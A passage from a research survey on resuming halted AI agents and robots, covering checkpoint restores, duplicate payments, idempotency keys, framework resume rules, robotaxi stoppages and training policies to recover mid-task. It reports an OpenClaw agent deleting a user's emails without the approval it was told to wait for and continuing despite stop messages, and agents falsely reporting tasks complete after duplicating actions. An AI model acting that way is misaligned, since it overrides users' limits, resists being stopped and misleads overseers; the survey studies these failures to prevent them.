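| Send txn7.pdf, check delivery and report success | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A checker that examines one action at a time can reject the second payment but can't detect that the receipt was never sent, because there is no action to examine. Deng and colleagues therefore record what has been done and what still has to be done before the successor proposes anything.

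The software first reads the tools' confirmations to extract completed effects, confirmed choices and verified details. It compares these with the user's request to find the remaining obligations. Fixed rules do this for structured tasks and a language model does it for customer-service conversations. In the invoice example, the resulting contract records that INV-42 is paid, requires delivery of txn7.pdf to the verified recipient, and permits sending and status checks but no further payment. The software then freezes the contract, so obligations stay in it even if the successor omits them.

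The successor next proposes a plan for all the remaining work and, where possible, tries it on a copy of the environment. Sending the receipt in the copy may return a different message number than in the real system, so the plan refers to "the number returned by the send action" instead of copying the value. Before the first real change, the software checks that the plan covers every obligation and does not repeat or reverse anything fixed. The software then runs the plan and counts an obligation as complete only when the real system confirms it.

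Deng and colleagues tested the method on five benchmarks of tool-using agents, with GPT-5.4-mini starting each task and GPT-5.5 available to take over. The average success rate was 70.8%, compared with 69.6% for GPT-5.5 alone, and the average cost was 34.6% as high. GPT-5.5 took over in only about 60% of tasks, so some of the saving came from those that GPT-5.4-mini handled alone. With GPT-5.6 Luna and Sol, the method also slightly exceeded the stronger model's success rate, at 22.0% of its cost. But with Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the success rate was 5.0 percentage points below that of Sol alone, at 57.4% of the cost.

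A comparison from the same handover points shows how much each stage contributed with the first pair of models. The costs are totals for the five benchmarks.

| Method | Average success | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Direct takeover | 58.9% | $68.82 |
| With the frozen contract | 62.1% | $47.06 |
| With the contract and a complete plan | 65.4% | $45.25 |
| With the plan checked before execution | 70.8% | $38.80 |

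The contract saved the most money, while checking the complete plan before acting increased successes the most. Direct takeover was less successful than using GPT-5.5 from the start, a pattern that Ganz and colleagues also found in their experiments with stronger successors.

The method cannot recover an obligation that is missing from the contract. In an audit, the contracts included 62 of 68 required changes. The request implied each of the other six without naming the item concerned. Later checks blocked four of these cases, but in the other two the agent wrongly reported that the task was complete. Some obligations, such as telling a customer about a fee, may also be absent from the tools' confirmations.

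If a real action fails partway through the plan, the software stops without undoing the earlier changes, and a later attempt needs a new contract based on the new state. The contract also protects earlier choices whether or not they were right. If the first model had already paid INV-42 twice, the successor would probably have to treat both payments as progress to preserve.

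## Restarts reported from systems in use

Developers have reported many cases of agents repeating a completed action, such as a payment, sometimes after a restart. Companies and public authorities have also described agents and robotaxis that failed after a stop, though the cause was often the surrounding software rather than the policy.

### What a restore brings back

Harnesses usually save a checkpoint after each step or turn. To restore one, the harness loads the saved data and calls the model again. All of this data is on machines the harness controls. Loading it does not undo a bank transfer or an email, because these changed something on another organization's server.

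Zheng, Song and colleagues (2026), in *When Can Agents Safely Checkpoint, Fork, Restore, and Merge?*, give the example of an agent buying one laptop for a school. The agent saves a checkpoint, obtains approval for one purchase and authorizes payment to a supplier. When it then returns to the checkpoint to compare a second supplier, its restored workspace shows neither the approval nor the payment. It may therefore request the approval again or continue with the second supplier as well.

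They propose a separate record of approvals and payments that the agent cannot modify and a restore does not rewind. The record must also link each call to its purchase. Otherwise, when the agent calls to approve a purchase after a restore, the harness cannot distinguish a repeat of an old request from a new one.

A crash adds uncertainty, because the harness may stop after it sends a request but before it receives the reply. *Agent libOS* (2026) describes a runtime that records each intended action before sending it. After a crash, there are three possibilities:

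- If there is no record of an intention, the action never started.
- If there is a record, but the system can certify that sending had not begun, it can cancel the action.
- If sending may have begun, the outcome remains unknown until the outside service supplies evidence of what happened.

The runtime never treats a timeout, a missing reply or a crash as evidence that an action failed.

### Why duplicate checks miss repeated requests

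Many online services let the sender attach a unique identifier, called an idempotency key, to each request. If a second request arrives with the same key, the service returns the first result without acting again. This works for an ordinary program that stores the key and resends the same request. A language model writes its request afresh after a restore and may produce a different key, so the service treats the repeat as new. This can happen even if the model always chooses the most likely token, because small rounding differences in the processor can change its output.

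*ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 12 agent frameworks and found reports of repeated or stale tool actions in all of them. CrewAI users reported duplicate emails, and users of the automation tool n8n reported repeated charges. None of the frameworks guaranteed that a tool call would take effect exactly once. Bug reports do not show how common these problems are, and some of the reported cases did not involve a restore.

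In a small test with simulated services, the researchers restored an agent to a checkpoint from before an action it had already completed. The agent repeated the action in all 10 runs, compared with none of 10 runs without a restore. With so few runs, the true rate could be as low as 74% at the 95% confidence level. The researchers chose the checkpoint positions, so the test does not show how often restores in ordinary use would cause repeated actions.

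The researchers propose keeping a log of irreversible tool calls outside the agent. After a restore, a second language model compares each new call with the log, ignoring details such as request numbers but checking the amount and recipient. If the action is the same, the agent receives the old result and the call does not run. If it differs, the software blocks it until someone explicitly starts a new branch of the task. The researchers did not build or evaluate this system, and warn that the comparing model could make mistakes.

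### How often agents damage half-finished work

Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong*, looked for harm in recorded runs from AppWorld, where agents write programs to operate simulated apps. They studied cases where a program failed after making some changes, such as adding a product to a shopping cart, and the agent then rewrote the program. These agents had to continue from partly completed work, as a restarted agent does, although nobody had halted them.

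In 30 of 143 confirmed cases, the agent then caused harm that remained at the end of the run. After adjusting for how they sampled the runs, Trofimov and Novikov estimate a rate of 24.6%, with a 95% interval of 15.6% to 34.4%. In 20 of these 30 cases, the agent duplicated an earlier action. In the others, it deleted data or made a wrong change for the first time, such as ordering the wrong product, which could also happen without a failure. The estimate may not apply widely, because more than half of the cases came from one model and nearly all involved the shopping app.

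They also tested idempotency keys in a pilot with 17 cases and one small model. Requiring the model to supply the keys did not detectably reduce harm, because the model gave a repeated action a new key.

A harness could instead compare the content of requests. In the recorded runs, this would have matched every harmful change in 14 to 18 of the 30 harmful cases. But it would also have matched necessary actions in 30 cases, such as putting a product back into a cart that the agent had emptied.

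Keys worked much better in Li's *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (2026), which reports 25,930 tests with nine recent models. When every service accepted keys, agents used them in 98% of runs, and the share of runs with duplicates fell from 28% to 4%. The difference from the pilot may come from the models, since the pilot used only a small one. Li's agents also kept their histories, so they could reuse the key from their first attempt. An agent restored to a point before that attempt no longer has the key, so the harness has to store it elsewhere.

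Without keys, an agent can check whether its first request succeeded. In Li's tests, the strongest models created duplicates in 0.5% of runs when an immediate check could show whether that request had succeeded, and in 56% when the request was still on its way.

Li proves that checking alone cannot always prevent duplicate actions. Suppose an agent gets no reply to a payment request. If the request was lost, the agent must eventually send another to finish the task. If the request is only slow, every check before it arrives gives the same result as if the request had been lost, so the agent will send another then too, and both payments will go through.

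A long halt may make checking more reliable, because a request that was in transit in the evening has probably arrived or failed by morning. An agent restarted after a few seconds may check while the request is still in transit. Some services offer no way to check. *Idempotency Is Not Recovery* (2026) found that preventing duplicates did not reveal whether an interrupted action had taken place. The tested software could find out only by querying the service afterwards.

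The wording of a tool's instructions can also affect what an agent does next. In *RetryBench* (2026), GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.4 retried less often in the same situation when "retry" came first in the list of possible actions. An agent's final report is not a reliable check. In 90% of Li's runs with a duplicate, the agent reported completing the task.

### Rules for software that resumes agents

Khan's *Resume Means Resume* sets out six rules for frameworks that save and resume runs. A computer-checked proof shows that a model system can follow all six at once. Khan then tested five frameworks, mostly with short programs that contained no language model, so the failures in the table are faults of the frameworks, not of a policy.

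| Rule | Meaning | Result of the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Prefix continuation | A run continues from its last saved state | CrewAI rebuilt the state from its starting values |
| Effect exactly-once | A completed action does not run again | CrewAI repeated completed actions, as did LangGraph after a crash |
| Fork determinism | If someone deliberately returns to a decision and answers differently, the new answer counts | LangGraph used the first answer again |
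| Checkpoint validity | The framework refuses to save invalid data | LangGraph saved invalid data |
| Consume-once | Only one restart can use an approval | LangGraph let several simultaneous restarts use the same approval |
| Recovery determinism | Identical saved records lead to identical decisions about what to repeat | LangGraph, the only framework tested, followed the rule |

CrewAI's duplicate action was hard to detect. A counter in the saved state was correct because CrewAI had recalculated it from the beginning, and the repeated action appeared only in a separate log. Developers who check only the saved state after a restart would miss such an error.

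The fork problem affected real agents too. When Khan ran LangGraph with two Claude models and changed the answer to an approval request, the agent followed the old answer in all 80 runs. A better model would not prevent this, because LangGraph never gives the model the new answer.

LangGraph ignored a second restart that arrived after the run had finished, but when 16 processes tried to resume the same run at once, the approved action ran 16 times in each of ten repetitions. The risk of duplication lasts about as long as the action takes. If an operator presses "approve" twice during a slow payment and two servers handle the clicks, both may send the payment. Khan's repair marks the approval as used in a shared database before the action starts. In tests with two processes, this let one continue and refused the other.

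Khan also proved that no framework can always handle a second answer correctly if an accidental repeat looks identical to a deliberate return to the decision. A repeat should have no effect, whereas a deliberate return should start a new branch.

Three of the frameworks can wait for an approval, and all three survived a crash during the wait without losing the request or repeating earlier work. Crashes in the middle of a step caused more problems. One framework, pydantic-graph, avoided duplicates then only because it could not resume at all.

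### Resuming day-long research runs

*ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) describes resuming agents that spend 12 to 24 hours on machine-learning research. Network failures, crashes and spending limits interrupted the runs, and each of the three harnesses needed a different method of resuming them.

The researchers' own harness, RG-Agent, saves the full transcript after each turn. If a crash leaves a tool call at the end without a result, the harness deletes the call before resuming to avoid confusing the model. But the command may have run before the crash. If it started a training job, that job could still be running, and the agent would have no reason to look for it based on the restored transcript. This risk is reasonable when repeating a command mostly wastes computing time, but the same method could lead an agent to make a payment twice.

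Claude Code's built-in resume function was unreliable at the time, so the researchers started a new session and gave it text from the old transcript, cut to 140,000 characters if necessary. This was in effect a handover, because the new session received only that text.

OpenAI's Codex sometimes responded to repeated failures by starting a new conversation without reporting an error, which lost all the earlier context. The researchers monitored its messages for a failed turn followed by a new conversation number, and when they saw this, they stopped Codex and resumed the original conversation. Anyone who checked only whether Codex was still running would have missed the problem.

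Garikaparthi and colleagues say that truncating the Claude Code transcript preserved enough continuity for their purposes. They did not compare resumed runs with uninterrupted ones, so the effect on research quality is unknown.

### Lost reasoning and a lost instruction

In March 2026, Anthropic changed Claude Code to make it cheaper to resume sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. The harness was supposed to delete the model's older reasoning once, when the session resumed. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, a bug made the harness delete it again at every later turn. Claude's context still contained its edits and tool calls, but less and less of the reasoning behind them. Users noticed forgetfulness, repetition and strange choices of tools.

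This is one of the clearest cases of a pause causing problems in a widely used agent. The model had not changed, so the fault was in the harness. The bug affected only sessions that had been idle for an hour, so tests that restart an agent after a few seconds would not have triggered it. This is partly why it got past code reviews and automated tests. Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause and fixed it on April 10.

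An agent can also lose information without stopping. When its history grows too long, many harnesses replace it with a summary, a process called compaction. The same model then continues with less information about its earlier work, much as it would after a handover.

In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta, asked an agent running on the OpenClaw software to suggest which emails to delete but wait for approval before acting. Goldman (2026) reports that this had worked for weeks in a small test inbox. In Yue's real inbox, the agent began deleting emails without permission. In a post quoted by Willison, Yue said that the large inbox had triggered compaction, which made the agent lose the original instruction.

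The explanation is plausible but unconfirmed. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, Yue had earlier deleted instructions telling the agent to be proactive, and was unsure whether any remained. If compaction did remove the instruction, the harness could have prevented the error by keeping the user's words outside the summary. RG-Agent does this by re-adding the original request after each compaction.

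Yue also sent several messages telling the agent to stop, but it continued until Yue ran to the computer. The model may have ignored the messages, or the harness may have delivered them too late. A stop button that blocks tool calls would not depend on the model's response.

### Robotaxis that stopped in traffic

In October 2023, a robotaxi operated by Cruise hit a pedestrian in San Francisco after another car had knocked her into its path. The robotaxi stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about six metres. Cruise later recalled its software because the collision-detection system could make a car pull over after a crash when it should stay still. The car's own software stopped it, so this was not an external halt, but the incident shows that a restart can be dangerous when the software has wrongly assessed what happened just before the stop.

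A power cut in San Francisco on December 20, 2025 stopped many robotaxis at once. Waymo's cars treat unlit traffic lights as four-way stops but sometimes request confirmation before proceeding. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that so many cars sent requests at the same time that responses fell behind. The confirmation system caused the delay, though a driving policy with more confidence at unlit signals would have made fewer requests. Waymo has since given its cars more information about power cuts so that they can proceed more decisively.

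SFCTA, the county transportation authority, says more than 1,500 cars stalled. People had to retrieve cars by hand in at least 63 cases. City officials reported no accidents or injuries from the stoppage, according to Euronews (2025), but SFCTA later reported that a Waymo car delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes.

Some of the stalled cars blocked one another, so a car could be ready to resume but unable to move. Stanford CIS, an internet-law centre, pointed out that operators might have to move certain cars first to free the rest. Waymo eventually suspended the service, told the cars to pull over and returned them to depots in waves, so many cars resumed with a different task from the one they had been doing.

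Two later stoppages in San Francisco had other causes. *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (Trock, 2026) reports that in July 2026, cars idling in holiday traffic ran out of battery and blocked roads for hours. A driving policy cannot restart a car with no power, so operators of electric robots need to monitor the battery during a halt. *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) reports that Waymo paused the service again in November after several cars got stuck on flooded streets. Those cars could not cope with the flooding, so releasing them might have achieved little unless the route or the water level changed.

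At least 100 of Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis stopped in Wuhan, China, on March 31, 2026. Caixin's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026) puts the first calls to police at 8:57 p.m. Police blamed a "system failure", according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). EVMagz, a less authoritative source, cites industry insiders who suspected that a built-in safety response had stopped the cars, and reports that the service later returned to normal. Neither explanation is detailed enough to distinguish a fault in the driving policy from one in the software around it.

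None of these reports shows how often restarts go well. Cars that wait for confirmation and then drive on safely do not make the news, nor do agents that resume correctly after a crash. The 63 manual retrievals in San Francisco amount to about 4% of the stalled cars, but some of the other 96% may have needed help from remote staff to resume. Waymo told California's regulator that it cannot always determine whether such help was necessary without an expert review of each stop. At a public hearing, the company also declined to disclose how long disabled cars had blocked traffic. To calculate a success rate, operators would have to record every restart, including the uneventful ones, and check what the car or agent did next.

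## Experiments on training for resumption

If people will halt a robot often, its developers can include interrupted tasks in its training. The closest experiments train robots on moments when a person took control and later gave it back. Nearly all of them test the policy on whole, uninterrupted tasks, so they show whether the extra data improved the policy overall, but not whether it resumes better after a halt.

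### Labelling the states a policy reaches

DAgger gives a cloned policy training data from the states that it reaches itself:

1. Train a policy on demonstrations.
2. Run the policy and record the states it reaches, including those that follow its mistakes.
3. Ask the demonstrator what they would have done in each of those states.
4. Add the answers to the training data, retrain the policy and go back to step 2.

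If the arm drifts to the left of a mug in step 2, the new data includes examples of moving back to the right. But it includes no restarts, because nobody halts the robot in step 2. Developers could add restarts by stopping the robot at random moments and asking the demonstrator what to do from rest.

Labelling every state takes a lot of time. *LazyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) adds that people find it hard to name the right action in a state they would never have reached themselves. In a variant called HG-DAgger, a person instead watches the robot, takes over when it is about to fail, and hands control back once the problem is solved. The next version of the policy trains on the original demonstrations and the person's actions during the takeovers.

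HG-DAgger collects training data from the person's actions after they take over from a state that the policy produced. It leaves out the policy's actions after the person hands back control, when the policy resumes from a state that the person produced. A poor resumption therefore affects training only if it goes so badly that the person has to take over again.

### The cost of switching control

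Each takeover also interrupts the person. Hoque and colleagues measure this burden in units of the time the robot needs for one action:

burden = L × C + D

Human intervention takes L × C + D time units, where L is the time it takes to switch control once, C is the number of switches and D is the number of actions the person performs. Each takeover involves two switches, so ten takeovers of two actions each take 20L + 20, while two takeovers of ten actions each take 4L + 20. If L is 30 because the person has to walk over to the robot, the totals are 620 and 140 time units.

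An earlier method, SafeDAgger, automatically switches control between the policy and the supervisor. It trains a classifier to predict whether their actions would differ by more than a set amount, and the supervisor has control for as long as the classifier predicts that they would. This can produce many short takeovers. LazyDAgger uses the same classifier to start a takeover, but it returns control only when the difference between the supervisor's actual actions and the policy's proposed actions falls below a second, smaller limit.

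Hoque and colleagues tested this on three simulated walking tasks, with a trained program as the supervisor, and found that it reduced switches by 79%, 56% and 46%. The supervisor sometimes had to act for longer, so the total burden fell only if each switch took long enough. The break-even switching time, L, was 0 for the first task, 4.3 for the second and 7.6 for the third.

The stricter rule is also a simple test of whether a policy is ready to resume, but it checks only one action at a time, so a policy could agree with the supervisor about the next movement and still fail ten steps later. The researchers tested the policies without takeovers in the walking tasks. They allowed takeovers in a trial with a real robot handling fabric, where LazyDAgger had a 60% higher success rate than SafeDAgger with 60% fewer switches. Those runs included resumptions, but the result also depends on how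 much of the work the supervisor did.

### Takeovers compared with more demonstrations

*Real-Time Operator Takeover for Visuomotor Diffusion Policy Training* (Ingelhag, Munkeby and colleagues, 2025) compared training on takeovers with training on an equal number of ordinary demonstrations. Each policy had ten 45-second trials in which a robot had to scoop as much rice as possible from one bowl into another.

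| Training data | Recorded time | Rice moved (mean ± standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 demonstrations | 272 s | 4.0 ± 4.0 g |
| 40 demonstrations | 574 s | 19.8 ± 12.9 g |
| 20 demonstrations, 20 takeovers | 378 s | 35.4 ± 11.0 g |
| 60 demonstrations | 869 s | 41.0 ± 13.5 g |
| 20 demonstrations, 40 takeovers | 466 s | 49.2 ± 9.4 g |

The first 20 takeovers clearly helped more than 20 further demonstrations, although the takeovers were much shorter. The later advantage, 49.2 grams against 41.0, is small enough to be due to chance with ten trials each.

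The system recorded the operator only while they held down a trigger. This left pauses out of the data, including any idle frames that could have taught the policy to start moving from rest.

In *I3L*, Ai, Luey and colleagues (2026) ran a larger comparison with eight tasks, six of them on real robots. They gave each policy either 100 more demonstrations or 100 runs with corrections, collected over four rounds of HG-DAgger. Average success rose from 25.6% to 58.3% with the demonstrations and to 93.9% with the corrections. The longest tasks took about two minutes. In one of these, preparing breakfast bowls, the robot succeeded in 1 of 25 trials before the extra training, 19 with more demonstrations and 24 with corrections. In another, packing books into a box, the figures were 3, 13 and 23.

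When the operator lets go of the controls in this system, the policy makes a new plan from the corrected state instead of continuing its old one. Ai and colleagues did not measure how often it then succeeded. Takeovers per run fell by 63.4% between the first round and the last. This is indirect evidence that the policy got better at resuming, because a policy that resumed badly would soon need another takeover. But takeovers would also fall if the policy made fewer mistakes in the first place.

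### Weighting the data around a takeover

Sirius, the system in *Robot Learning on the Job* (Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues, 2023), also keeps the policy's own actions in the training data, but weights parts of each run differently. Human actions during takeovers make up half of the weighted data. The 15 actions before each takeover, which span about two seconds, get zero weight because the person evidently thought the robot was doing something wrong. Demonstrations keep their original share, and the policy's other actions make up the rest. The weight of each kind of data is its intended share divided by its actual share, so if takeovers are 5% of the recorded steps, each of those steps has a weight of 0.5 / 0.05 = 10.

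The researchers tested Sirius on two simulated assembly tasks and two tasks on a real robot, inserting gears and packing coffee pods. They ran 100 trials per tested version in simulation and 32 per method on the real robot. After three rounds, they report success rates 8% higher than the best previous methods in simulation and 27% higher on the real robot. These figures are for the policy working alone from the start of the task.

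Unlike HG-DAgger, Sirius trains on what the policy did each time a person handed back control. Most of these examples should be resumptions that went well, because a person helped until every task was complete and Sirius gives no weight to the moments before another takeover. However, Liu and colleagues do not mark the examples as resumptions or give them extra weight.

Keeping the policy's own actions can also do harm. Ai and colleagues compared the two approaches on two simulated tasks. On moving strawberries, HG-DAgger reached 92.8%, the Sirius weighting 78.8%, and training on all the data with equal weight 10.8%. On fetching a radio from a fridge, the figures were 90.0%, 71.6% and 88.0%. Apparently, the policy should not have copied many of its own actions.

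### Returning to a familiar state before correcting

In *RaC* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2025), when the robot goes wrong, the operator first moves it back to a state that is common in the demonstrations, then shows it how to complete the current step. For example, if a coat hanger misses the collar of a shirt, the operator pulls the hanger back and inserts it again. The policy trains on both movements, so it learns to retreat and retry by itself.

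Retreating is often easier to learn than the task, because many positions are good enough to start from but only one puts the hanger in the collar. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the robot can always get back, its chance of succeeding within k attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

With p = 0.5, three attempts give 87.5%. This assumes that attempts are independent and that a failed one does no lasting damage.

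Hu and colleagues tested three tasks on a real two-armed robot (hanging up a shirt, sealing a container and packing a takeaway box), with 60 trials per policy, and a simulated assembly task, with 100 trials per policy. After training on five hours of data, the robot hung up the shirt in 78.3% of trials. An earlier system had reached 75% on a similar task with about 89 hours of demonstrations. With 60 trials, the true success rate could be from about 66% to 87%, so the result is much stronger evidence that the new method needs less data than that it succeeds more often.

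A policy that has learned to retreat might also cope better if its arm moves during a halt. But RaC deliberately leaves resumptions out of its data by ending each run as soon as the operator finishes correcting. Hu and colleagues argue that if the policy continued, its later steps would begin from states that it and the person had produced together, which it would not meet when working alone. Ending runs early gave better results in their simulated task. However, a robot that people will often interrupt needs practice in those jointly produced states.

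*ARMADA* (2025) also combines rewinding with human takeovers. It reports that rewinding made its intervention rate higher than Sirius's at first, but that the rate fell by 23.3 percentage points over two rounds of further training, compared with 8.8 for Sirius.

### Success after a restart in mid-task

In *FailPoint-X*, Li, Yan and colleagues (2026) measured success starting from the middle of a task. They ran the vision-language-action model π0.5 on simulated tasks and saved the states in which it was failing, such as after a missed grasp or a dropped object. An operator then took over from some of these states and completed the tasks, producing 2,320 recoveries for training.

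To test a policy, the researchers restored a saved failure that was not in the training data, cleared the policy's stored images and queued actions, and let it continue under the original instruction for up to a minute of simulated time. They used 240 of these failures, with three attempts at each. They also tested the policies from 437 ordinary starts, once with the one-minute limit and once with a shorter limit of 1.1 times the average demonstration length. Every retrained policy received the same number of training updates.

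| Further training | After a mid-task restart | Ordinary start, one minute | Ordinary start, shorter limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.2% | 43.9% | 33.6% |
| More training on the demonstrations | 22.5% | 46.2% | 34.1% |
| Recoveries only | 51.9% | 14.0% | 0.5% |
| Half recoveries, half demonstrations | 45.3% | 27.5% | 2.7% |

Training on recoveries more than doubled success after a restart, while more training on the original demonstrations made almost no difference. The gap between the two was 29.4 points (95% interval 16.9 to 44.7). The effect varied between groups of tasks, from a loss of 1.4 points to a gain of 73.6.

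However, the policy succeeded much less often from ordinary starts, partly because it had become slower. The operator had steered with a slow hand controller, and the policy seems to have copied that pace, since 59 of its 61 successes came after the shorter time limit. Mixing in demonstrations restored some of the lost success, but only when the policy had a full minute.

Ai and colleagues also trained policies on takeovers, but theirs did very well from ordinary starts. The researchers kept all the original demonstrations, and their operators steered with arms jointed like the robot's, which may have allowed more natural movements. Without a direct comparison, it is unclear which difference mattered. Either way, a developer who trains a policy to resume should also check that it can still do the whole task.

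These restarts are harsher than most halts because every one begins in the middle of a failure, whereas an operator may stop a robot that is doing well. They are also gentler in that the simulator restores the exact physical state, so the arm does not sag or lose its speed, and nobody moves anything. Li and colleagues also used one operator and trained each policy only once.

### Preparing the restart instead of the policy

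Retraining may be unnecessary if the surrounding software can put the robot into a state covered by the policy's training. *Profiling a Frontier Agent with EBench* (2026) shows why such help may be needed. In its tests, a general-purpose agent sometimes steers a robot directly and sometimes hands part of a task to the policy π0.5. Each time, the policy receives the original instruction but no record of completed stages, so it can undo them. In one run with a teacup, a saucer and a teapot, five calls to the policy ended with the robot's hand empty and used 540 of the first 1,602 simulated steps. The run reached its 2,000-step limit, although the agent completed the same scene in 1,631 steps without the policy.

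Before each return of control to the policy, the software in *Body and Soul* (2026) moves the robot until the target is visible and within reach, keeps hold of anything already in the gripper, and gives the policy an instruction for the current stage only. It checks for progress after the policy has taken a short burst of new actions. In one run, the policy kept delivering a knife when it should have fetched a peeler, even after the software had reworded the instruction. The software then guided the gripper to the peeler and returned control to the policy, which completed the task. One success does not show how reliable this method is, but the same steps would suit a restart after an operator's halt.

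### Noise, missing images and unfinished plans

Developers can also create unfamiliar states while they record demonstrations. A method called DART adds random noise to the demonstrator's commands. If the noise pushes the arm a centimetre to the left, the demonstrator steers back, and the recording then includes an example of correcting that error. LazyDAgger similarly adds noise to the supervisor's actions during takeovers. The robot executes the noisy action, but the training data stores the original, so the policy learns the correction.

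This kind of noise prepares a policy for a small displacement of its body, such as an arm that has sagged a little. It also widens the spread of the demonstrations, and Simchowitz and colleagues showed that a wider spread can keep small errors from growing exponentially. It would not help much with a mug that has moved across the table, an outdated memory or an arm that has lost its speed.

Real-time chunking makes each new chunk of actions fit the previous one while the robot is running. Developers can instead train the policy to do this by giving it the first few actions of a recorded chunk and having it predict only the rest. This addresses the mismatch between a new plan and the arm's current movement. After a halt, however, the arm is not moving, so the software should give the policy no earlier actions. The training has to include that case, or the restart will present another unfamiliar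 input.

*Adapting Vision-Language-Action Models to Unknown Visual Disruptions During Execution* (Lee, Seo and colleagues, 2026) uses the unexecuted part of the old action chunk to adjust the policy during a task. If the camera image suddenly becomes unclear, the old chunk still reflects the earlier, clear view, so the method trains the policy to agree with it. On a real robot, this raised average task progress from 0.49 to 0.61 under visual disturbances. The method might help after a halt in which somebody knocked the camera. If they instead moved a mug the robot was reaching for, it would train the policy to reach for the wrong place.

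*Learning to Act under Visual Interruptions with Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) trains policies with some camera images missing. This training made two models more robust on simulated household tasks. Like a halted policy, a policy whose camera cuts out has a gap in its observations, but the robot is still moving during the gap.

### Detecting a failure and returning to a saved point

*Rewind-IL* (Zheng, Seenivasan and colleagues) presents a method that needs no retraining. The method monitors a policy that predicts action chunks, and when the policy appears to be failing, it moves the robot back to an earlier pose and restarts the policy.

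To detect a failure, the software compares each new chunk with the plan from one step before. Both cover many of the same future moments, so they should nearly agree as long as the task is going well. The score is the average squared difference between the two plans:

score = mean of (earlier planned action − newly planned action)²

The software calculates this score throughout ten successful runs and sets the alarm at a level that only about one step in a thousand exceeded.

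A vision-language model reviews the demonstrations in advance and marks safe points for the robot to return to, such as the moment just after a grasp. During a run, the software tracks how closely the policy's internal representation of the scene matches each safe point, and stores the robot's command at the closest match. When the alarm goes off, the software repeats the stored command for the latest safe point the robot has passed, clears the queued actions and lets the policy plan again.

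The detector averaged 95% accuracy, with failures and normal runs weighted equally. It did much better than the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far the current state is from those in normal runs. Ingelhag and colleagues had suggested using that distance to decide when an operator should take over. In Zheng and colleagues' tests, it caught 81% of failures but also wrongly flagged 65% of normal runs. This result is a reason for caution about using distance from the training data to decide whether a halted policy may resume.

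The researchers tested six tasks on a real two-armed robot, with 20 runs per task in each condition. In the disturbed runs, a person interfered until a step visibly failed, then stopped interfering. For example, the person reopened a drawer the robot had closed.

| Condition | Policy alone | With Rewind-IL |
|---|---|---|
| Undisturbed | 66.7% | 80.0% |
| Disturbed | 18.3% | 76.7% |

Success in the disturbed runs comes close to measuring resumption, because the robot has to recover from an outside event to complete the task, but the robot kept running while the person interfered instead of being halted. Zheng and colleagues also did not test a version that detects the failure, clears the queue and continues from where the arm is, so some of the gain may come from those first two steps rather than from moving the arm back.

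### When rewinding helps

Pakdamansavoji's simulator experiments seem to conflict with the Rewind-IL results, since policies did worse when rewound after a change in what they could see. The results are compatible because the rewinds happened at different times. In CALVIN-MAX, the software rewound the arm as soon as the change appeared, when most policies were still on course. Rewind-IL waits until the policy's plans become inconsistent, when there may be little useful progress left to lose.

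Let c be the probability that the policy completes the task from where it is, and r the probability that it does so from the saved point in the remaining time. Rewinding helps only if r is greater than c. If the image blurs when an arm has almost reached a light switch, c is high, so the arm should carry on. Rewinding is more likely to help an arm that has missed its grasp and is hovering over an empty spot, because c is low and returning to a familiar pose lets the arm try again.

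The value of r also depends on whether the saved pose still fits the scene. Suppose the last safe point comes just after the robot picked up a hammer, and somebody has since taken it away. The robot would return to that pose with an empty gripper and might carry on as if it were holding the hammer. As future work, Zheng and colleagues list checking the scene before rewinding and finding a collision-free path back.

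If the robot was doing well before an operator halted it and little has changed, it should usually continue in place, since a halt alone is not evidence of failure. It should still be able to rewind if it then gets into trouble. The detector might help with this decision. Before releasing the robot, the software could have the policy plan from a fresh image and compare the result with its plan from before the halt. A small difference would suggest that little relevant to the policy has changed, though nobody has tested the detector this way.

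### Reinforcement learning from mid-task states

A reinforcement-learning agent in a simulator can practise restarts if developers begin some of its training episodes mid-task. The starting states can be saved from earlier runs by the agent, another policy or a person, or created by randomly changing the robot's pose. Witty and colleagues' Amidar agent trained on varied starts by taking 50 random actions at the beginning of each game, and the humanoids did so by starting in random poses.

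This increases the overlap between training and restarts. In the earlier example, the arm was at rest halfway to the mug in 0.1% of training steps but 10% of the steps after a restart. Suppose 20% of training episodes now begin in that state, each episode lasts 200 steps, and the arm takes ten steps to get moving. The state's share of training steps rises to about 1.1%, so it is about 9 times as common after a restart as in training, down from 100 times.

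The saved state has to include whatever the policy will have at a real restart. If every episode begins with an empty memory, the agent practises handover rather than continuing in place, even when the arm starts halfway to the mug. To practise continuing, it also needs the memory from that moment, which becomes stale as training changes the network. If the task has a real deadline, the saved state should also include the time left.

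*FailPoint-X* found no clear benefit from training on failures as well as recoveries. One of its policies used a reinforcement learning method that gives recoveries a reward of +1 and failures −1, estimates the value of each action, and trains more often on actions with higher values. It succeeded in 53.5% of mid-task restarts, compared with 51.9% for plain cloning of the recoveries, a difference well within chance. The value estimates were also poor, and on average gave actions from failed runs more weight than actions from recoveries.

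### Language agents trained on unfinished runs

For a language agent, cutting a recorded run in half and training the model to continue it adds little by itself if the history before the cut is unchanged. A model trained on the complete run already learns to predict each action from the text before it, so its training covers continuing from every point in the run.

To teach resumption, developers have to change something at the point of interruption. They can replace the history with a summary, let a fact go out of date, move a file or leave a mistake in the inherited work. The training pairs for TicToc changed the elapsed time. Half-finished coding tasks, such as those from KC and Budathoki's 181 stopping points, could supply examples for handovers. The model should then train only on the successor's actions, because training on the predecessor's actions would also teach it to make the predecessor's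 mistakes.

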